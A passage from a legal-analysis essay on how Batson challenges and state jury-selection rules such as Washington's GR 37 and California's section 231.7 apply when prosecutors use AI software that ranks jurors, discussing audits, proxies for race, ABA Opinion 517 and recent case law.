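The comparison depends on how precisely the reason is described. In *Pitchford v. Cain*, the prosecutor said that two of the struck jurors had brothers convicted of *violent* offences. If the prosecutor in the running example gives the same reason, and the model recorded only whether a juror had a convicted relative, some of the five white jurors may no longer be fair comparisons. The auditor must then check the questionnaires to find out what the relatives did.

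Lawyers also give several reasons for a single strike. Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Pitchford* adds that the juror who came back late had a history of mental problems, and that the young father had no opinion on the death penalty. Few seated jurors will match a struck juror on every point. Re-scoring works better than the ordinary comparison here because the auditor can remove the reasons one at a time and see whether the model's recommendation changes.

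Ten jurors are still very few. If the auditor replays the model on 50 past panels with the same mix, there will be 200 Black and 300 white jurors with a convicted relative, enough to tell a consistent pattern from chance. The Mississippi data allow the same comparison for human prosecutors. Dunn and Zhuo looked only at jurors who had an accused family member but had never been accused themselves and did not know the defendant. Prosecutors struck 56% of them, and struck the Black jurors at a significantly higher rate than the others. Guo and colleagues estimate that having a family member or friend accused of a crime accounts for about 22% of the variation in the racial gap from one juror to another, and that the next most important trait, having a relative or friend in law enforcement, accounts for 8.5%.

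A convicted relative is thus a reason that deserves a comparison whenever a lawyer gives it, with or without software.

### Did the lawyer ask everyone the same questions?

Re-scoring uses only the jurors' recorded answers. In the running example, six white jurors are on record as having a convicted relative. But if the prosecutor asked every Black juror about relatives and only some of the white ones, white jurors who weren't asked may also have a convicted relative. Their scores would be 10 points too low, and no test of the model would reveal it, so the auditor also has to look at the questions each juror was asked.

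Lawyers call unequal questioning of this kind "disparate questioning", and courts have mostly measured it by counting. Effenberger, Blume and Wells (2023), in *Quantifying disparate questioning of Black and White jurors in capital jury selection*, used language-processing software to analyse transcripts of 17 capital cases in South Carolina. The transcripts contained over 26,000 questions from judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The study compared the questions put to Black and White jurors by number, topic, complexity and parts of speech.

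Prosecutors' questions to Black and white jurors differed significantly in length, complexity and sentiment, according to *Analysis of court transcripts reveals biased jury selection*, Cornell University's account of its researchers' work. Prosecutors also asked Black jurors more explicit and graphic questions about methods of execution, which can push people to say they could not impose a death sentence. Judges' and defence lawyers' questions showed no such differences.

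The contrast between prosecutors and judges is the most persuasive part of the study. If Black jurors drew more follow-up questions only because they more often voiced doubts about the death penalty, judges would probably have asked them more about it too. The contrast does not fully rule out that innocent explanation, since a prosecutor has more reason than a judge to pursue a doubtful juror.

In six of the 17 cases, a judge had ruled that the prosecutor illegally removed jurors because of race. Effenberger and colleagues could tell these six cases from the other 11 by combining their measures. But a formula that weighs 16 measures can separate almost any 17 cases into any two groups, even if the measures are meaningless, so the combination needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to build it. Judges' rulings are also an imperfect standard. Some of the 11 prosecutors may have discriminated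 without a court finding it, and if the judges in the other six cases also relied on the questioning, the software is partly reproducing their reasoning.

The researchers want larger studies with more varied cases, but they are optimistic about using the software. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Identify Biases in the Jury Selection Process* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2023) quotes their suggestion that lawyers could use it at trial as well as on appeal, because the analysis is almost instantaneous. It seems better suited to appeals. The South Carolina transcripts contain about 1,500 questions per case, whereas an ordinary trial may produce a few dozen, too few for reliable measures of length or tone.

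The earlier study *Examining Jurors* used a slower method. O'Brien, Grosso and Taylor adapted a coding system previously used for conversations between doctors and patients, and applied it to the questioning of 792 potential jurors in 12 North Carolina capital cases. They chose the cases at random, which makes the findings easier to generalise to other capital trials in the state.

None of this work examines questions that software proposed, though vendors such as the start-up Jurypicks are interested in the idea. If a program suggests different questions for different jurors, a lawyer may question Black and white jurors unequally just by reading from the screen, so an auditor would need the list of suggested questions as well as the transcript.

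## Proving purpose when a model chose the juror

At best, the audit in the running example lets the defence show that the model's strikes fall mainly on Black jurors, and that postcode, not the convicted relatives the prosecutor mentioned, accounts for the gap. The judge still has to decide whether anyone removed these jurors because of their race. No court appears to have ruled on a *Batson* objection to a strike that software recommended, so any prediction of how a court would decide has to start from rulings about human lawyers.

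### Whose purpose counts

A peremptory strike belongs to the party, but the lawyer makes it, so the judge looks first at the lawyer's reasons. A client who tells a lawyer to keep Black people off the jury also has a discriminatory purpose, and few judges would uphold the strikes just because the lawyer personally had nothing against those jurors. The American Bar Association takes the same view of professional discipline in Formal Opinion 517 (July 2025). As Black quotes it, lawyers can commit misconduct without intending to discriminate if they "may be advancing someone else's intent to do so".

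A consultant whom the party hires for the trial is in much the same position as the client. The vendor of an off-the-shelf program is less closely tied to the case, since it built the model before the case began and sold it to many customers. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for harm done by AI systems, calls this the "neutral vendor" puzzle, after the defence in the employment suit *Mobley v. Workday* that a company supplying only software falls outside the discrimination statutes. It argues that discriminatory results were easy to foresee. That would be a good reply in a negligence suit, but under *Feeney* foreseeing a result is not the same as intending it.

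Asking about a model's purpose leads back to the people who built it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs. The "trainer" takes past cases and an outcome to predict, and produces the "screener", which scores new people. The screener follows mechanically from people's choices of outcome, available inputs, training procedure and data, so any discrimination enters through those choices. For juror software, the judge would ask why the vendor's staff chose to predict acquittals and why they gave the model a postcode. Any of them could have acted because of race, and their emails may show it.

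*Beyond More Accurate Algorithms* summarises the law professor Aziz Huq's argument that intent, explicit or implicit, is a poor tool for judging how algorithms interact with existing inequality, and that courts should rethink equal protection law for algorithms. A trial judge hearing a *Batson* objection cannot adopt this proposal because it would require changing the law.

### Five prosecutors with the same strike list

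The eight strikes could come from very different situations, and the transcript might look identical in all of them.

The easiest case for the defence is one where the tool openly scores race and the prosecutor knows it. If he tells the judge that the program marked a juror down partly for being Hispanic or Black, he loses at step two. In *People v. Ojeda*, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a prosecutor's explicitly race-based explanation for striking a Hispanic juror was not a neutral reason. It also held that the trial judge was wrong to supply neutral reasons that the prosecutor never gave. By the same logic, a judge could not uphold the strike in the running example by pointing to the harmless inputs that the model also weighs.

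A prosecutor would more likely mention only the harmless inputs, which moves the dispute to step three. In *Snyder v. Louisiana*, the Supreme Court left open whether a party can save a strike motivated in substantial part by race by proving that race made no difference to the result. Nobody can reliably determine whether race changed a human lawyer's decision, but an auditor can neutralise a model's race input and run the list again. Suppose two of the four Black jurors drop off the strike list and the other two, Ms A and Mr B, stay on it. Race decided the first two strikes. Whether the strikes of Ms A and Mr B stand depends on the question the Court left open.

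If the vendor hid the race input from the prosecutor, only the vendor knowingly acted on race. A judge who treats the vendor like a hired consultant would find a violation, but a judge who considers only the prosecutor's intent would not. Finding a violation seems better, since the right belongs to the juror, and she lost her seat because someone deliberately used her race.

Prompts can contain the same kind of admission. In a civil case at the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2020), the plaintiffs' lawyers said in open court that race and sex shaped the jury they wanted, and they used all their strikes on men who were not Black. A dissenting judge would have ordered a new trial for that reason. A lawyer who asked a chatbot for the strikes most likely to produce a jury of a certain race would leave a similar statement in the log.

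Suppose the prosecutor knows that the score relies on postcode, a strong proxy for race, rather than on race itself. If the vendor has told him that postcode predicts nothing among jurors of the same race, a judge would probably find a violation. Judges have rejected more substantive proxy reasons. Materials from the New Jersey Courts recount a New York case in which Judge Motley found that the defendants had hidden discriminatory motives behind neutral explanations for striking only Hispanic and African-American jurors. She then found that the plaintiff had done the same thing to white men. The plaintiff's side said it was avoiding pro-management jurors, but New York's business community was so heavily white that the excuse "offers easy cover for those with discriminatory motives".

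Judge Motley was deciding whom to believe, and the plaintiff had struck only white men. The prosecutor in the running example also struck four white jurors. If his proxy has some predictive value of its own, a judge could reasonably accept that he used it for that value.

Under *Feeney*, a prosecutor does not show discriminatory intent merely by continuing to use a model after an audit reveals a racial disparity. The audit did not explain the disparity, so he may believe that the model is picking up jurors' answers that are relevant to the case. He would probably win if the defence had no other evidence. But he can no longer credibly claim that the pattern surprised him, and the judge can ask what he did after reading the audit.

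Another prosecutor may never have looked into how the program ranks jurors. Asked for his reason, he says truthfully that the program ranked the juror near the bottom. Under *Purkett v. Elem* that answer probably passes step two, because it doesn't mention race. *The Red Bow Tie Problem*, a note on *Pitchford v. Cain* by the law firm FMG, compares such answers to striking a man for his red bow tie. That reason passes step two, and the court then decides at step three whether it is true. Here the reason is true, so the defence will usually lose unless the vendor's purpose counts.

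Wilson Elser's *How Model Rule 8.4(g) Applies to Peremptory Challenges in Jury Selection* (2025) warns that blind reliance on software could lead to a *Batson* violation. That is too strong for a lawyer who honestly didn't know of a problem, but fairer for one who suspected a problem and deliberately didn't ask, because a judge might treat him as if he knew. The defence must still show what he avoided learning. If he avoided learning only that the model strikes more Black jurors, he is no worse off than the prosecutor who read the audit and kept using the model. If he avoided learning that race was an input, he is close to a lawyer who used race knowingly.

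The last prosecutor uses a model that his office trained to imitate its own past strikes. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that a hiring model trained to predict whom managers hired, instead of who works well, will absorb whatever bias the managers had. They think this could amount to disparate treatment on certain assumptions. Guo notes that Doug Evans struck 41 of the 42 Black jurors he could have struck in Curtis Flowers's trials. A model that copied those strikes closely would remove almost every Black juror.

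Without a race column, how closely a model could copy past strikes depends on its other inputs. Dunn and Zhuo found that jurors' recorded answers were poor substitutes for race in predicting strikes by Evans's office, so a model given just those answers would reproduce only part of the pattern. Adding surnames and addresses would probably let it reproduce much of the rest.

If the office knew what it was copying, a violation is likely. Courts already accept an office's past practices as evidence. According to a Texas Appleseed brief, Miller-El objected at his 1986 trial to the Dallas prosecutors' historic practice of excluding Black jurors. The trial judge dismissed the objection under the old *Swain* standard, but in 2005 the Supreme Court counted the practice as part of the evidence of discrimination.

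An auditor can also document that the prosecutor's explanation doesn't match the model. The prosecutor will say that he struck jurors who leaned towards acquittal, but this model never predicted how anyone would vote. An office elsewhere that bought the tool without knowing its origin would still have a good defence, because other people had the discriminatory purpose, in other trials.

Training on verdicts instead of strikes would not fully solve the problem. Only jurors who sat on a jury have a vote to learn from, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem. An office that struck nearly all Black jurors would have votes from only the few Black jurors it trusted most. A model trained on those votes could overestimate how readily Black jurors convict, so an auditor should not assume the direction of the error.

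### Turning down an equally accurate model

A prosecutor who keeps using a model after an audit is much more vulnerable to a finding of discriminatory purpose if someone offered him a less discriminatory tool that worked as well. This idea comes from disparate impact law. In the three-part test that Cen and colleagues describe, the plaintiff shows that an employer's practice has unequal results, the employer justifies the practice, and the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same goal. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that such alternatives are often available because many models can be equally accurate while selecting different people, and some burden one group more than others do.

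*Batson* does not require a party to use a less discriminatory alternative, but refusing one can be evidence of motive. Justice Kennedy's suggestion about the bilingual jurors in *Hernandez* rested on the same reasoning. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some people defend the disparate impact rule as a way to uncover hidden motives, because a manager with no good neutral reason for a harmful practice may have a discriminatory one.

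Suppose the vendor has two models, and each correctly classifies 400 of 500 past jurors. On the same 50 past panels, 200 of the 400 strikes Model A recommends are against Black jurors, compared with 120 for Model B. A ranking unrelated to race would average 100. The vendor sends the prosecutor this comparison before the trial and offers to switch him to Model B for free. He keeps Model A and gives no reason. *Feeney* protects someone who accepts a racial burden to get something he wants. Accuracy cannot be the prosecutor's reason for keeping Model A, because Model B is equally accurate, and the main difference he knew about was the number of Black jurors each model would remove.

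Murthy and colleagues report a real case of equal accuracy, in which adding demographic features such as race did not change their best model's score. A lawyer who could use either version and chose the one that includes race would have trouble explaining why. The researchers plan to release their code and data on publication, and others could then measure how strikes would be distributed by race under each version.

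One weakness of this kind of evidence is that "equally accurate" is vague. With 500 test jurors, each accuracy figure has a 95% interval of about 3.5 percentage points either way. A prosecutor also cares mostly about the jurors at the bottom of the list, where Model A might be better even if the two models tie overall. The auditor should therefore compare how often each model was right about the jurors it would have struck. Employment law has no agreed standard either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some courts have asked for an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the federal employment regulator has suggested "comparably effective".

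Timing matters more in a *Batson* dispute than in an impact case. *The Legal Duty to Search* says that an alternative must actually exist and cannot be speculative. Proving purpose also requires that the prosecutor knew about it. If a defence expert builds a fairer model two years after the conviction, it shows that the harm was avoidable, but not that the prosecutor rejected a fairer option. Even a prosecutor who did reject one may have had an ordinary reason, such as reluctance to change software the night before a trial.

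A prosecutor could also answer that switching to Model B *because* it removes fewer Black jurors would be a decision about race. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that pursuing fair representation through race-conscious policies raises serious constitutional problems. But neither model looks at any juror's race, so choosing Model B, unlike changing individual strikes to balance the totals, does not involve marking anyone down for being white. A white juror whom Model B struck and Model A would have kept might still object, and it is unclear whether the law would support that objection.

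### What Opinion 517 asks of lawyers

Lawyers can violate the ethics rules without a discriminatory purpose. Opinion 517 interprets the ABA's Model Rule 8.4(g), which makes it misconduct to discriminate in legal practice when the lawyer "knows or reasonably should know" that the conduct is discriminatory. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer reasonably should know what "a lawyer of reasonable prudence and competence would ascertain".

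Rule 8.4(g) exempts "legitimate advice or advocacy", and the opinion explains how that exemption applies to strikes. Its two main conclusions, as set out in *Navigating Jury Selection Ethics* (Blazejewski, 2025), are that a strike that violates jury selection law is never legitimate advocacy, and that a strike the law permits, such as one based on age or marital status, does not breach the rule even though the rule lists those traits.

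The opinion treats software much as it treats clients and consultants. *ABA Committee releases new Formal Opinion on discrimination* (2025) quotes its conclusion that a lawyer may not accept "AI software's guidance" when the lawyer knows or reasonably should know that the resulting strikes will be unlawful discrimination. According to Herman, the opinion warns that incomplete, inaccurate or biased training data can make such tools discriminate by race or sex. Lawyers must understand, in general terms, how the program works. Blazejewski connects this to a 2024 ABA opinion that requires lawyers who use AI to understand what a tool can and cannot do or consult someone who does. According to Black, lawyers should also avoid a program if they have reason to believe that its recommendations are unlawfully discriminatory.

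A lawyer must ask a human adviser for the reasons behind a suggestion. Thomas Spahn, a lawyer at McGuireWoods, summarises the opinion as allowing a lawyer to rely on a client's or consultant's suggestion after that inquiry, if the reasons are sincere, legitimate and not a pretext. That test does not transfer well to software, because a program cannot be sincere and the reasons it prints are unreliable. The lawyer's duty to understand how the program works therefore matters more than the program's explanation.

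A breach of the rule is still not a *Batson* violation, mainly because the required states of mind differ. A careless lawyer can fail the "reasonably should know" standard, while *Batson* requires somebody to have acted because of race. The rule is also only a model rule, which some states have adopted and others have not, as Herman points out. A disciplinary body enforces it by punishing the lawyer, whereas a trial judge who upholds a *Batson* objection protects the juror's place on the jury.

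A comment attached to the rule also states that a trial judge's finding of discriminatory strikes does not by itself establish misconduct. Discipline carries a higher burden of proof, ABA Journal reports, and the lawyer may be able to explain the strikes more fully in a disciplinary proceeding than during jury selection. Trial judges often have to rule quickly, and lawyers may hold back part of their reasoning to protect a client's confidences or trial strategy.

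The opinion's passage on software does not clearly cover a race-blind model with an accidental proxy, which is probably the most common case. A lawyer breaches the rule by making strikes that he should have known were unlawful, but under *Batson* a strike is unlawful only if someone acted with a discriminatory purpose. If neither the lawyer nor the vendor had one, there was no unlawful strike for him to have known about, however lopsided the list. The passage makes sense if the program uses race or sex as a criterion, or if the purpose of a client or vendor can make the strike unlawful.

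### Does opacity make *Batson* obsolete?

Serra argues that *Batson* becomes obsolete once lawyers delegate strikes to statistical models. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Lawyers hand strike decisions to models trained on data that reflect and amplify social bias.
2. These models use neutral-looking factors, such as postcodes and surnames, that correlate with race.
3. No court can detect algorithmic bias that lacks discernible intent.
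4. No judge can look for race-neutral reasoning behind a strike when a proprietary system hides it.
5. So *Batson* cannot reach discrimination by these tools.

The claim about correlated factors is safe to make. The starting premise is plausible as a warning, but nobody has measured it for commercial jury tools, and recent tests of language models in hiring have found gaps in both directions.

The first problem is the claim about detection. An auditor can detect bias that no one intended by replaying the model on past panels, but without intent the judge has no ground for calling that bias unlawful under *Batson*. The claim about hidden reasoning concerns a separate problem, access to the model. Ordering the vendor to open the model would solve that problem but would not supply the missing intent. Serra's conclusion needs both claims, and one can hold where the other fails.

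Kleinberg and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. They compare algorithms with people, who may lie about their reasons and often do not know them. They describe an experiment in which a stranger asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. About 60% of people agreed when the stranger gave no reason, and 94% agreed when he claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed. People respond to the form of a reason, often without noticing, and a lawyer explaining a strike can be just as mistaken about his own motives.

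An auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a lawyer's decision. A third party can also train a new model using the vendor's stated outcome, inputs and data. If the new model predicts noticeably better than the vendor's, the vendor may have tampered with the training or neglected it.

Kleinberg and colleagues attach a large condition to this optimism: someone must save the training data and every other component and make them available. Without such safeguards, they write, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now. So they do not really contradict Serra's account of a market where vendors keep their models secret. They also assume a tool trained to predict one stated outcome over many similar decisions. A lawyer who pastes questionnaires into a general-purpose chatbot has no such tool, so asking why the developer chose a particular outcome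 to predict for jurors would get no useful answer.

The table applies both arguments to the five prosecutors.

| What the prosecutor did | Likely result under *Batson* | What opening the model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tool that he knew scored race | Violation | Which strikes depended on race |
| Relied on a proxy that he knew was strong | Violation if it predicts nothing apart from race; otherwise the judge must decide whether to believe him | Whether the proxy has any value of its own |
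| Saw an audit showing a disparity and carried on | No violation on that ground alone | The cause of the disparity, and perhaps a fairer model that he turned down |
| Never looked | No violation, unless the vendor's purpose counts | Evidence about the vendor, and almost nothing about him |
| Used a model that copied his office's discriminatory strikes | Violation if the office knew what it was copying | The outcome the model learned to predict, and whose decisions it learned from |

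Serra is right about the prosecutor who never looked, and largely right about the one who saw only a disparity. But they are protected because *Batson* does not forbid an unequal result that nobody wanted, not because the model is opaque. The defence could have every weight and every line of training data and still lose. For the other three, Kleinberg and colleagues have the stronger argument, provided that someone kept the records and a judge orders their release. A prosecutor who kept his list in his head would be harder to catch than one who used software and saved everything.

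### Which findings help at which step

Most audit findings help at only one or two of the three steps, and a few are of little use without a separate fact about the lawyer.

| Audit finding | Where it helps | What it needs alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| This panel's strikes fall unequally by race | Step one | Nothing more for a first showing, if the gap is large |
| The model does the same on many past panels | Steps one and three | At step three, evidence that the lawyer knew or that the vendor intended it |
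| Race is an input | Step two if the lawyer cites it, otherwise step three | Proof that the lawyer followed the score |
| The inputs together reveal race | Barely at any step | Proof that the model uses the information |
| Changing the postcode changes who is struck | Step three | A stated reason that leaves out the postcode, or proof that the lawyer knew |
| The postcode predicts nothing among jurors of one race | Step three | Proof that the lawyer knew |
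| Kept jurors of another race fit the stated reason | Step three | The saved questionnaires |
| The lawyer overrode the model for white jurors only | Step three | The full ranked list, including jurors he kept |
| The lawyer turned down an equally accurate, fairer model | Step three | The offer, with its date |
| The model learned from an office's past strikes | Step three, and sometimes step one | Proof that the office's strikes were discriminatory |

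Nearly all of this evidence matters at step three, where the judge has the least time. *Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations*, a law review article, argues that the doctrine offers defendants opportunities on appeal that it does not offer at trial. An appeal also suits an audit, which takes weeks. But an appeal court ordinarily works from the trial record, so the defence needs to get the ranked list, the inputs and the lawyer's stated reasons into that record before the jury panel leaves.

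### Serra's proposals and the objections to them

Serra does not want to ban these tools. She thinks they could give public defenders and small firms analysis that only wealthy litigants could previously afford. She wants courts to replace the intent test with objective standards based on the pattern of strikes, widen challenges for cause so that lawyers rely less on peremptory strikes, and require audits of AI jury selection systems.

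An objective standard is the only item on her list that would directly reach the prosecutor who never looked. However, a pattern of strikes on a single panel is weak evidence. In the running example, chance alone would put at least four Black jurors among the eight strikes about 9% of the time, so a standard strict enough to catch this prosecutor would also catch some who ignored race. It could also tempt lawyers to strike white jurors to even out the numbers. *The Objective Batson Standard*, a comment in the UCLA Law Review, finds that courts in Washington State have applied the state's objective test inconsistently and not always in line with its wording. That is a fair criticism of the judges, but rulings under the intent test have hardly been consistent either.

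Widening challenges for cause is the weakest of the three proposals. It would let lawyers remove openly biased jurors without using a peremptory strike, but removals for cause have no numerical limit and can also fall unequally. Matthew Cole, in the Washington University Journal of Law & Policy, urges judges to scrutinise the motives of parties who bring these challenges, and suggests giving a party extra peremptory strikes to offset lopsided removals. That remedy runs counter to Serra's. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* quotes the law professor Thomas Ward Frampton, who thinks the Supreme Court has "insulated the challenge-for-cause process from meaningful review". Software that can supply neutral reasons for a peremptory strike could just as easily draft an argument for removal for cause.

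Compulsory audits would help most if courts also dropped the intent test, because a measured disparity would then bear directly on whether the strike was lawful. Under *Batson* as it stands, a lawyer whose model fails an audit learns that it has a disparate effect, and one whose model passes has a certificate to show the judge. Someone would also have to decide what counts as passing, and vendors could change the model soon after the audit. Requiring vendors and lawyers to keep the model, its training data and its outputs would avoid the argument over thresholds, since experts could examine the records when a dispute arose. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that storing everything could be expensive for services like web search, where models change constantly. A vendor that scores a few dozen people per trial would have far less to store.

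## State rules that drop the intent requirement

Since 2018, Washington State has had the kind of objective standard Serra wants. Under its General Rule 37, a judge must refuse a peremptory strike if an observer could see race as a factor in it, whatever the lawyer intended. California, New Jersey and Connecticut have adopted their own versions, and Arizona has abolished peremptory strikes. *The End of Batson* (Frampton and Osowski, 2024) reports that about 67 million people, 18% of the US population, live in those five states. If a prosecutor never looked into how his software ranks jurors, his strike would probably be allowed under *Batson* but could be refused in Washington.

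### Why Washington changed its rule

At the murder trial of Kirk Saintcalle, a Black man, prosecutors questioned Anna Tolson, the only Black person in the jury pool, far more than anyone else, largely about racial prejudice in the legal system. They then struck her from the jury, citing her inattention and the recent killing of her friend. Washington's supreme court upheld the strike in 2013 but wrote that *Batson* was not robust enough to combat discrimination. By then more than 40 Washington appeals had raised *Batson*, and no court had reversed a conviction because a trial judge wrongly rejected a *Batson* objection.

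The court later set up a workgroup to draft a new rule. Prosecutors wanted one that essentially repeated *Batson*, while one of the two co-chairs decided that only abolishing peremptory strikes would work. The justices adopted the reformers' most protective draft.

### What the rule requires

Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection* allows either party or the judge to object to the strike of a juror. The objector only has to cite the rule, with no initial showing required. The striking lawyer must then give reasons, and the judge must deny the strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it. This observer knows that unconscious and institutional biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have unfairly excluded jurors in Washington. The rule covers civil and criminal trials.

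In Washington, the judge should consider how the lawyer questioned the juror, whether the lawyer asked other jurors different questions, and whether the lawyer kept jurors who gave similar answers, all of which is also evidence under *Batson*. The judge should also consider whether the stated reason for the strike "might be disproportionately associated with a race or ethnicity", and whether the party has struck one group disproportionately in this case or in past ones. An auditor's finding that a juror's address tracks race is therefore directly relevant to the ruling in Washington, while under *Batson* it is nearly useless without proof of what the lawyer knew.

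Seven reasons are presumptively invalid:

- prior contact with law enforcement officers
- distrust of law enforcement, or a belief that officers engage in racial profiling
- a close relationship with someone whom police have stopped or arrested, or who has a conviction
- living in a high-crime neighbourhood
- having a child outside marriage
- receiving state benefits
- not being a native English speaker

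The rule in effect contains a legal list of proxies for race, which its drafters chose because of their past association with discrimination in Washington juries. Nobody has to show that a listed reason correlates with race in a particular county. Surnames, church membership and renting a home are not on the list, so an objector would have to show that they might be disproportionately associated with race.

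A separate provision covers a juror's conduct, such as seeming inattentive, avoiding eye contact or giving confused answers. A lawyer who relies on such conduct must give notice so that others can verify it, and the reason is invalid without corroboration.

### How Washington's courts have applied it

In *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), the Washington Supreme Court reversed a conviction after prosecutors had struck two jurors of colour. It held that appeal courts should decide whether an observer could see race as a factor in a strike without deferring to the trial judge.

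The Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Bell* (2025) shows how little a challenger needs to prove. The state had struck juror 39, a person of colour, who had told the defence lawyer, "I wasn't paying attention. I lost track." The trial judge added that he had noticed the juror's mind drifting, and that the state had also struck an apparently white juror who lost track of the questions. The supreme court still ordered a new trial because the state had kept other jurors who asked for questions to be repeated, inattention has a history of being used to justify discriminatory strikes, and the strike removed one of only two people of colour likely to sit on the jury.

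That count would be very weak evidence of intent, because three random strikes among 19 jurors would remove at least one of two particular jurors 30% of the time. But the majority held that intent is not part of the analysis, and that the drafters made the rule overinclusive to make it effective.

The majority's reading of the conduct provision is harder to defend. The rule accepts corroboration from "the judge or opposing counsel", but the majority required both to agree on additional evidence that the juror's inattention was more than a momentary lapse.

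In *State v. Hogan*, the Washington Supreme Court held that the rule protects jurors of any race, but it upheld the state's strike of a white juror with "significant concerns about the criminal justice system", a reason the rule lists as presumptively invalid. The state had kept jurors of colour with similar views and struck two other white jurors who held them. It had also asked jurors similar questions, and the record supported its doubt that this juror would speak up in deliberations. Evidence about the rest of the panel can therefore support a strike as well as undermine it, and a prosecutor might commission an audit to defend a strike.

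### California's longer list

California's legislature passed its version in 2020, and it applies to criminal trials in which jury selection began in 2022 or later. Section 231.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, whose current text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 645* (2025), covers gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin and religious affiliation as well as race and ethnicity. A judge must uphold an objection to a peremptory challenge if there is a "substantial likelihood" that an objectively reasonable person would view one of these as a factor in the challenge. The statute defines that as more than a mere possibility but less than more likely than not, which is a higher bar than Washington's test of whether an objective observer "could" view race or ethnicity as a factor.

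In other respects California is stricter on lawyers who strike jurors. It lists 13 presumptively invalid reasons, including a juror's neighbourhood, whether or not it has much crime. Several of the additions cover disputes that challengers lost in the US Supreme Court. They include personal appearance, which would have covered the man with long, unkempt hair in *Purkett v. Elem*, and the ability to speak another language, which would have helped the bilingual jurors in *Hernandez*.

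California also made comparative juror analysis a basis for presuming a reason invalid. A reason for striking a juror is presumed invalid if it applies equally to a juror of another group whom the lawyer questioned and kept, even if the two jurors have nothing else in common. To overcome any of these presumptions, the lawyer must show by clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would see the reason as unrelated to the juror's group and that the reason bears on the juror's ability to be fair.

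The California Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in July 2026, in *People v. SanMiguel*. According to Daily Journal's *Liu's long fight against bias in the jury box* (2026), a prosecutor had struck the last Latino in the jury pool, saying he made less eye contact than others and had little to say. The trial judge agreed with those observations but never asked why they mattered, though the statute requires both confirmation and an explanation. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court interprets Justice Liu-influenced statute to prevent discriminatory jury selection* (2026) explains that even if the presumption is not rebutted, the judge must still weigh any other reasons and the circumstances. The justices sent the case back to the appeal court for that analysis.

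Section 231.7 was due to extend to all civil trials on 1 January 2026, but a bill signed in October 2025 limited the extension to civil rights cases, civil commitment and damages claims over hate crimes. Most known buyers of jury-ranking software are civil lawyers, so much of the market falls outside the statute. The same bill allows a lawyer's or office's past strikes to be used as evidence only for public offices, such as those of prosecutors and public defenders.

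### New Jersey, Connecticut, Colorado and Arizona

New Jersey and Connecticut announced their rules in the summer of 2022. Both states dropped the first showing and the need to prove purpose, and now presume certain neutral reasons invalid.

In June 2025, Colorado's supreme court adopted a much weaker rule than Washington's, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court adopts scaled-back racial bias rule* (2025). A committee appointed by the court had twice backed a rule like Washington's, while all 22 of the state's elected prosecutors opposed a similar bill. The justices removed the list of invalid reasons for striking jurors. Judges may consider unconscious bias because it "may contribute or lead to purposeful discrimination", but they should not speculate about motives. Justice Samour wrote that *Batson* restricted what the court could do. That explanation is weak because Washington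 had adopted its rule seven years earlier under the same federal precedent.

Arizona's supreme court considered both a reform modelled on Washington's and California's rules and a petition from two judges to abolish peremptory strikes. It chose abolition, partly because many people involved thought the other states' reforms "too woke", according to Frampton and Osowski.

| State | Adopted | Protected groups | When a judge must refuse a strike | Presumptively invalid reasons |
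|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2018 | Race and ethnicity | An objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor | Seven, plus uncorroborated conduct |
| California | 2020, for trials from 2022 | Race, ethnicity, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin, religion | A substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view group membership as a factor | Thirteen, plus conduct without confirmation and an explanation |
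| New Jersey | 2022 | All groups in the state's anti-discrimination law, including disability and marital status | A reasonable, fully informed person would find that the strike violates the ban | Yes |
| Connecticut | 2022 | Race and ethnicity | The strike "legitimately raises the appearance" that race or ethnicity was a factor | Yes |
| Colorado | 2025, in force January 2026 | Race | Purposeful discrimination, to which unconscious bias may contribute | None |
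| Arizona | 2021, in force January 2022 | Everyone | There are no peremptory strikes | None needed |

### The *Pitchford* strikes under Washington's rule

In *Pitchford v. Cain*, the trial judge never decided whether the prosecutor's reasons were genuine. A Washington judge would not have to make that decision, and three of the four strikes would start out presumptively invalid.

| Prosecutor's reason | On Washington's list? | What else the judge would weigh |
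|---|---|---|
| Returned to court 15 minutes late | No | Whether other jurors were late, and whether the prosecutor kept them |
| Brother convicted of a violent offence (two jurors) | Yes, as a close relationship with someone convicted | Whether white jurors with convicted relatives stayed |
| Young, unmarried and a father, like the defendant | Partly, as having a child outside marriage | Whether the prosecutor kept young white jurors |

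The list makes no exception for violent offences. In a similar case, *California v. Jaime* (2023), a prosecutor struck a juror whose cousin had a murder conviction, and the California Court of Appeal found that the state had offered nothing to rebut the presumption.

Youth is on neither list, but it may still be an unsafe reason for striking a juror. Justice Gordon McCloud's concurrence in *Bell* cites *State v. Lahman* (2021), in which a Washington appeal court reversed a conviction because the prosecutor focused on an Asian-American juror's youth and lack of life experience. That played into stereotypes about Asian Americans, and the record did not show how old the other jurors were.

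The juror who came back late is the hardest case. The judge could confirm the lateness, and the juror's history of mental problems is not on the list either. But under the Washington rule, judges also consider a party's other strikes, including those in past cases. An observer who knew the record of this prosecutor, Doug Evans, could see race as a factor even in a strike for lateness.

Under such rules, the dispute over whether Pitchford's lawyers made their argument in time would also largely disappear. In *Hogan*, the Washington justices wrote that saying "GR 37" is enough to preserve an objection. In California, an appeal court reviews a strike even if no one compared jurors at trial.

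### When the only reason is a score

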